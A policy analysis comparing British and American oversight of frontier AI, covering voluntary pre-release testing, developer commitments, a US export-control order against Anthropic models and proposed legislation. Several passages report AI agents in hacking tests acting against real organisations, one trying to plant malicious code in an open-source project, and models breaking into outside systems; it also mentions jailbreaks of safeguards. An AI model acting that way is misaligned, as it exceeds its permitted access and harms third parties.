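The previous Conservative government had chosen to work through existing regulators. Its 2023 white paper set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. Each regulator was to apply them within its own field, without new powers. The laws these regulators enforce cover data protection, competition, equality, product safety, employment and online safety.

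This arrangement works best when someone uses AI for something a regulator already polices. In January 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act over sexual images people had made with Grok. But none of these regulators is responsible for checking whether a developer contains a model properly while testing it, or whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* adds that many regulators lack resources, powers and technical expertise.

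### What the AI Security Institute receives

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, arguing that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)). Kyle (2025) renamed it the AI Security Institute to reflect its focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, nearly three times the number of model evaluators at the EU AI Office. Some of its technical staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

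The Institute is a research body inside a government department, and companies give it models because they choose to. The government's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, for example, is voluntary and not legally binding. Voluntary access can still be extensive. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers versions of its systems that the public never sees, at several stages of development, along with internal security information. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, explains that testers also tried to get around early safeguards, and that Anthropic changed its defences in response. Testers can still find problems after a model's launch, but timing matters because before launch the developer is still choosing its safeguards.

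The Institute can also work fast. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model. Mythos was the first model to finish the Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Companies and the Institute both have reasons to keep some results private, since details could help attackers or reveal trade secrets. When the Institute published its first results in May 2024, it identified the five models only by colours, so readers could not tell whose model had done badly. It now names models in many of its reports. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models performed against a realistic company network with no deliberately built-in weaknesses. The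 testers switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary user could get from them.

The Institute has also been open about its own failures. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet, and one had tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project. The Institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later (AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*). OpenAI's attack on RubyGems stayed hidden for four months. Anthropic, whose model was responsible for most of the Institute's incident, then paused some outside hacking tests, and the Institute had no power to make it continue them.

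### Do developers keep voluntary promises?

The Institute's access depends on a promise leading developers made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. Within months there were reports that the Institute could not get access to some models, and a committee of MPs raised the matter in 2024 (Computer Weekly). Developers had made other promises around the same time, and researchers have since tried to score them.

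Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a detailed scoring scheme to rate 16 signatories on the eight pledges that companies made to the White House from July 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The average score for that pledge was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

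These scores measure what companies had disclosed. A company with excellent security that said nothing about it would score zero, and companies have better reasons to withhold information about security than about any other subject. The average is also low partly because it includes signatories such as Adobe and Salesforce, which are not frontier developers. Even so, a government can place little reliance on a promise that outsiders cannot check.

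At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish, by the next summit in February 2025, frameworks for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. A few more companies joined later. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found twelve frameworks and graded them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would still have scored only about half marks. The criteria are demanding, and the companies never agreed to meet them. The scores also measure what the frameworks contain, not whether anyone follows them. Most signatories did publish something, but the documents were thin.

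### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short report 22 days later, and a fuller one with the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities only on 28 April. A Google executive had said that the release was "experimental" and that the report would come with the full launch. By then Google had offered the model to all its free users.

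In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, which accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments and setting "a dangerous precedent". They objected to the late report and to Google's failure to say whether any government had tested the model. Google told *TIME* that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the Institute. It acknowledged that the Institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release.

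Google could argue that it had kept to the wording of the Seoul text, which sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model and asks companies to explain how, "if at all", governments take part in their assessments. But the parliamentarians were right that the purpose of testing a model before release is to learn about its dangers while the developer can still act on them. Their letter was roughly the strongest response available in Britain, because no official had the job of deciding whether Google had broken its commitments, and there was no penalty if it had.

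### September 2026: Washington asks to go first

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without giving it to the Institute first. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the Institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, but Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests it was not. Three weeks later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the Institute would not get these models either.

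The reason was that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was because "they're American companies" and that it had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The policy can't have been applied strictly, since the Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month.

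British ministers raised the matter with the companies and with Washington. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The next day Narayan told Parliament that the Institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The Institute was shut out for about six weeks at most, but during that time two of its most important suppliers launched models it had not seen.

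Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute wrote that any British strategy relying on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "is unserious", because Washington now treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that a body dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. McBride's diagnosis fits the facts better, because Britain lost Washington's goodwill rather than the companies'. Anthropic and OpenAI had been willing to share their models until the US government asked them not to.

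### Agreement or a legal duty

Reynolds fears that developers would respond to a law by keeping their newest models out of Britain. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law. Officials also worry that the Institute could lose its early access if a new regulator is created. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

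Companies do sometimes withhold products, but OpenAI's withdrawal from Italy in 2023 lasted less than a month, and Italy is a smaller market than Britain. A legal duty is more likely to reduce the quality of testing than to keep products out of Britain. A company under such a duty could hand over a finished model shortly before launch, with the minimum of documents, and stop sharing the early versions and unfinished safeguards that have made the Institute's work useful. On technical depth and speed, the evidence supports testing by agreement.

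The case for relying on agreement to guarantee access is much weaker, since Britain lost access in September without having passed any law. A British law might not have prevented this. Mythos 5.1 was not on sale in Britain, and the EU, which has a law, also lacked access to it that month. A testing duty could have covered Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the same model, but Anthropic might then have had to choose between obeying British law and following a White House request.

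Voluntary agreement is weakest after a test is done. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of any power to demand a model, require incident reports or halt a release. If the Institute finds a danger and the developer disagrees, the developer decides what to do. The committee wants Britain to protect voluntary cooperation and add legal duties. That is better than choosing between them, because some duties do not put early access at risk. For example, a company can report a break-in without handing over an unreleased model.

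Cortez warned that informal arrangements tend to become permanent, and in Britain ministers now even cite the access they get by agreement as a reason not to legislate. They are nevertheless seeking some powers through an amendment, tabled on 19 October, to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly protects essential services such as hospitals and water supply. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's aim modestly, as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The details will come in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry, so even if Parliament passes the clause, developers will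 not know for some time what it requires of them.

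## The United States: controlling frontier AI without a federal statute

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI either, although most of the leading developers are American. Like Britain, it relies on companies to let officials test their models. But it also controls exports, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used that power against two new Anthropic models, which the company then withdrew worldwide.

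### Why Congress has not passed a law

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, House members from opposite parties, worked together on one of the main ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that their draft would override state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act followed in July, and Trahan and Obernolte led its original version. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) called it potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

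In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, negotiated with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

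By 29 September the talks had stopped. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the parties had no agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections. On the same day Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his own Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, and Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

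Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would have let the government block a model only if the government showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic then promised to rewrite that wording.

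State law complicated most of these proposals. Companies want one national rule instead of many local ones. People who want strict oversight would lose existing binding rules and might get a weaker national one. An agreed bill would also need the president's signature, and Donald Trump still opposed legislation in late September, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that consensus was "elusive" and that technology had overtaken the House's earlier proposals. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) summed up his position as a promise of "steady hands" but no legislation.

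Industry opposition is only part of the reason for the deadlock. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described technology executives' increasingly urgent warnings meeting political resistance in Washington. But Anthropic's draft suggests that a company can sincerely want a law and still prefer one that leaves it most of the decisions.

### State laws and a federal rule that never took effect

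Some states have passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. Neither law lets officials stop a release. California's definition of an incident mostly covers cases in which someone dies or is injured, so a break-in that harmed only computers may not count.

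Private plaintiffs may test the law before state officials do. Duball reports that a legal advocacy group and a law firm have brought a class action against OpenAI in California over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. They rely on the state's computer-fraud statute and argue that OpenAI cannot use its agents' autonomy as an excuse.

In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. The order required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the department never made the rule final.

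The Defense Production Act was written with factories in mind, so Biden also stretched a statute when he used it. He did so to obtain information, whereas his successor would stretch a different statute to restrict a product.

### Testing agreements and the order of 2 June

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models under agreements with developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two agreements in August 2024, which gave it access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025, and testing continued.

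CAISI cannot block a release, and a company that stops cooperating breaks no law. The British agreements are similar in that respect. However, CAISI belongs to the same department as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, while Britain's AI Security Institute is not in the same department as the country's export control regulator. A developer that lets CAISI find a dangerous capability is therefore informing a department that can act on it under export control law.

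On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI that created a voluntary window of up to 30 days in which the government could examine the most capable models before release. Officials had been worried since April, when Anthropic announced how good its Mythos model was at hacking. An executive order directs federal officials and cannot by itself impose duties on companies. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also quotes a disclaimer in the order that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

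The disclaimer limited only what officials could do under that section of the order. It did not affect the powers Congress had already given the Commerce Department.

### Eighteen days in June

| Date (2026) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department sends its letter, and Anthropic switches off both models for everyone |
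| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | Legion Legaltech sues the government |
| 26 June | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the last restrictions on Anthropic's models |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about reported "jailbreaks", ways around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with crimes. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*).

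The department used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company, privately and in writing, that it now needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security, the department sends these letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and public restrictions often follow. The letters are useful because a public rule takes time to write, and foreign buyers can stock up in the meantime.

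A typical letter concerns specific customers, but Anthropic's covered everyone in the world except American citizens, lawful residents and a few others. It applied even to foreigners living in the United States, so a British engineer in Boston could no longer use Fable 5. An online service seldom knows its users' citizenship, and violations of export law can bring large fines and, if they are wilful, prison. Anthropic could be sure of complying only by switching the models off for everyone.

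Access returned in stages, first for a group of trusted partners. On 30 June the department lifted all remaining restrictions. Anthropic made commitments to the government during this period, when it could not sell its newest products and had no published standard to cite.

Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 followed a similar course, but the data protection authority there issued a public order that gave its reasons. In the American case, outsiders guessed at the legal basis for four days until a news organisation published the letter.

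### Is answering a prompt an export?

The department cited two provisions. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes in a defined set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. It lets BIS require a licence by individual notice where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach such a use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of this provision odd, because the order covered people of every nationality and officials did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The department could answer that a Chinese agency can work through a person of any nationality, but that includes Americans, whom the letter left free to use the models.

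The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It lists notifying a person that a licence is required as an example, so it fits the letter much better. But the controls are for technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. The department would have to show that advanced AI models had been through that process, and a letter sent three days after a launch could not have taken its place.

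Either provision applies only if there is an export, which ordinarily means sending an item out of the country. The regulations also treat the release of technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. How well this theory works depends on what the foreign national receives.

| Situation | Theory | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A foreign employee in California works directly with the model's weights | Deemed export | Fairly strong, because the weights are the technology |
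| A company copies the weights to a data centre abroad | Ordinary export | Strong, because the weights leave the country |
| A French citizen in Boston sends the model a question and reads the answer | Deemed export | Doubtful, because the user sees only the answer |
| A French citizen in Paris does the same, using a server in the United States | Ordinary export | Doubtful, because the model stays on the server |

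Harvard Law Review explains why the last two are doubtful. BIS said in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. BIS has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. A Fable user is much like a cloud customer and never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

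The department's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train its own, so that access gradually gives away part of what the weights contain. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this, so it cannot easily dismiss the point. Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to software. Under the regulations, giving a foreign national a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from the program to its source code.

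The analogy helps Anthropic but is imperfect. Someone who owns a finished program already has nearly everything of value, whereas distillation gives the user an ability they did not have. However, distillation takes a huge number of questions, so the risk of it would justify limiting heavy or suspicious accounts but not cutting off a Belgian student who asks for help with an essay.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a narrower theory. If an answer contains information necessary to develop a controlled item, the answer may itself be technology, and the company plainly releases it to the user. This theory would fit the danger more closely than a ban by nationality. But it does not justify the June letter, because the department restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled item that their answers might help to build.

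Anthropic had another possible defence, an exception for software that is already widely available. This is hard to reconcile with the main objection, that nobody exported anything. If users never receive the model, the company can hardly argue that it has already distributed the model to the public. A litigant can plead both in the alternative, but the main objection is stronger.

In its last days the Biden administration issued a rule that would have taken a more regular route, putting the weights of the most advanced models on the public list of controlled items. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later, with no listing to rely on, the department controlled two models by private letter. Harvard Law Review considers the president's sanctions powers a poorer fit, partly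 because Congress has barred their use against "informational materials".

### The lawsuit

On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government in the federal district court in Washington. It argued that neither the statute nor the regulations treat using a model over the internet as releasing it, and that the order unlawfully restricted informational materials.

A week later the department lifted the restrictions. American courts normally dismiss a case as moot once the government has withdrawn the challenged measure, but they make an exception when the government could easily do the same thing again and the measure would always end before anyone could get a ruling. An order that lasted eighteen days is a good candidate for that exception. Unless a court applies the exception, the department's theory will remain untested, and the department could use it again for the next model.

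Export law also makes such cases harder to win. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual federal rules on notice, comment and judicial review. The health groups in the e-cigarette case could argue that the FDA had skipped the required procedure, whereas someone who challenges an export order has to argue that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. The developer itself also has a reason to negotiate, because the department it would be suing decides whether it gets a licence.

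The FDA's 1996 tobacco rule was in place for four years before a court struck it down. An agency whose action lasts less than three weeks may never have to defend its reading of the law.

### OpenAI's limited launch and the unpublished framework

Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI had its own new model, GPT-5.6, ready for general release. It had shown the government its plans and what the models could do, and officials asked it to begin with a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed and told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, publicly called this "bad news" and said he was working towards general availability. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to proceed.

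The government held up two leading developers within a month. OpenAI's wider launch waited about twelve days, while the restrictions on Anthropic lasted eighteen. OpenAI had the easier time because it had not yet sold its model and so had no customers to cut off. The episode taught other developers that they were better off asking the government before a launch, although Meta's dealings with its Irish regulator had suggested the opposite.

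OpenAI broke no law by agreeing, and could in theory have refused. But its managers had watched the department shut down a competitor's product two weeks earlier. Wu defends this kind of pressure for new industries and Brito distrusts it, but in this case the government had already carried out its threat.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the "voluntary framework" that the June order had called for. It did not publish the text but invited AI companies to review it (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026). Several senators wrote to ask what it contained. CAISI also halted its public reports on AI models, which removed one of the few ways for outsiders to learn what government testers were finding.

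Officials relied on no published rule in September either, when they asked developers to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Emergency power or secret licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Without having signed a regulation, the executive now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets access. Others who disagree with the think tank about much else have described the result similarly. A bill by the Democratic senator Adam Schiff would require official approval before a company releases an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) observes that this would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

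The think tank fears abuse. In its hypothetical examples, an administration counts one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leaves the other out, or holds back a model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but the present arrangement would let a president do these things without publishing a reason, and the people harmed might never find out.

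Since February the Defense Department had been trying to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", after a dispute over a contract for classified work. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic. Just Security notes that it was unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic's models in June, and that some observers suspected a connection to the dispute.

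It is reasonable to suspect that the government was punishing Anthropic, but officials also had a technical reason to look at the company first, because Mythos was the first model to complete the British institute's simulated attack on a computer network. They then restricted OpenAI's next model within two weeks and lifted the order against Anthropic within eighteen days. A government bent on punishing one company would probably have done neither. Still, Anthropic got an order and OpenAI a request. This may be because Anthropic had already launched its model, or because of the earlier quarrel, but the department has never explained its choice.

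Speed is the strongest argument for the government's action. If officials believed that people could turn a newly released model into a hacking tool, they had reason to act quickly, but no statute had been written for the purpose and Congress was not going to pass one in a week. Secrecy also had some justification, because a public account of a jailbreak shows criminals how to use it. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the order against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

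The government's case does not explain why the order restricted access by nationality. A jailbreak works equally well for Americans and foreigners, so much of the danger would have remained if Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners. The order reduced the risk mainly because Anthropic could not tell its users apart. If Anthropic was right that other models had the same weaknesses, its customers could switch to one of those, and if it was wrong, officials could have said so without describing the method. Either way, rival developers had no standard for deciding what to fix.

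Export controls also could not have prevented the incidents that came to light that summer. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' systems during the developers' own tests, and no foreign customer was involved. Export rules can control who uses a model, but they give officials almost no power over what a developer does with it in its own laboratory.

Both sides could accept Just Security's conclusion that private orders to single companies may be the department's only option unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules.

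### The accord of 29 September

Next, on 29 September, Trump signed a public agreement at the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. JD Vance, the vice president, praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

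The companies agreed to set up internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough authority. They also agreed to bring in an independent external auditor and create a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text leaves open whether Congress might later turn these steps into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, "almost like a constitution".

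The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misused AI, but Duball points out that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission. The commission is the obvious agency to enforce an accord like this one, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers and has treated broken public promises as deception.

Opinions of the accord were divided. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the government should trust companies so much to police themselves, given the recent hacking incidents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's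 chief executive, signed the document and told reporters the same day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. The audits are the most valuable part, because developers have been worst at keeping the voluntary commitments that outsiders could not check. But each company hires its own auditor, and nobody inspects AI safety auditors. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, though federal law sets the standards for those audits and a public board inspects the auditing firms. Congress created that board in 2002, after large accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

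In early October Trump put the work under a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the force and the six companies met and agreed on some.

By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", a direct response to the summer's break-ins (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee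 review their compliance by the end of January. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

A company could therefore meet every deadline without being audited. The dates still help, because outsiders can check on 1 January whether each company has named an auditor. They could check less under the August framework.

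### Three bills in December

In the same week, members of Congress introduced stronger bills than those that had stalled in the autumn. Hashim and colleagues compare three of them. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department to run a testing system for advanced models, and would let the government block a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws. This removes one of the main obstacles from the earlier talks, but companies that wanted a single national rule may object.

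| Bill | Who would test the models | What it would require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Government safety standards, which apply to models used internally as well as released ones |

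The SAFE AI Act would give the government more control over a developer's own work than anything the administration has tried. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of research done by AI systems. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would include a model breaking into a third party's systems during a test, which the export rules can't cover and, on one reading, neither can the EU's AI Act.

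It is also the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, although Trahan is still talking to Obernolte about her bill. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but overriding a Trump veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

Hashim and colleagues criticise the SAFE AI Act's timetable because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. However, the commerce secretary would almost immediately gain the power to halt a model by emergency order. EU legislators did the reverse, putting duties into effect before powers. Under the American draft, if another case like that of June 2026 arose while standards were still being set, officials could use a power that Congress had written for such cases.
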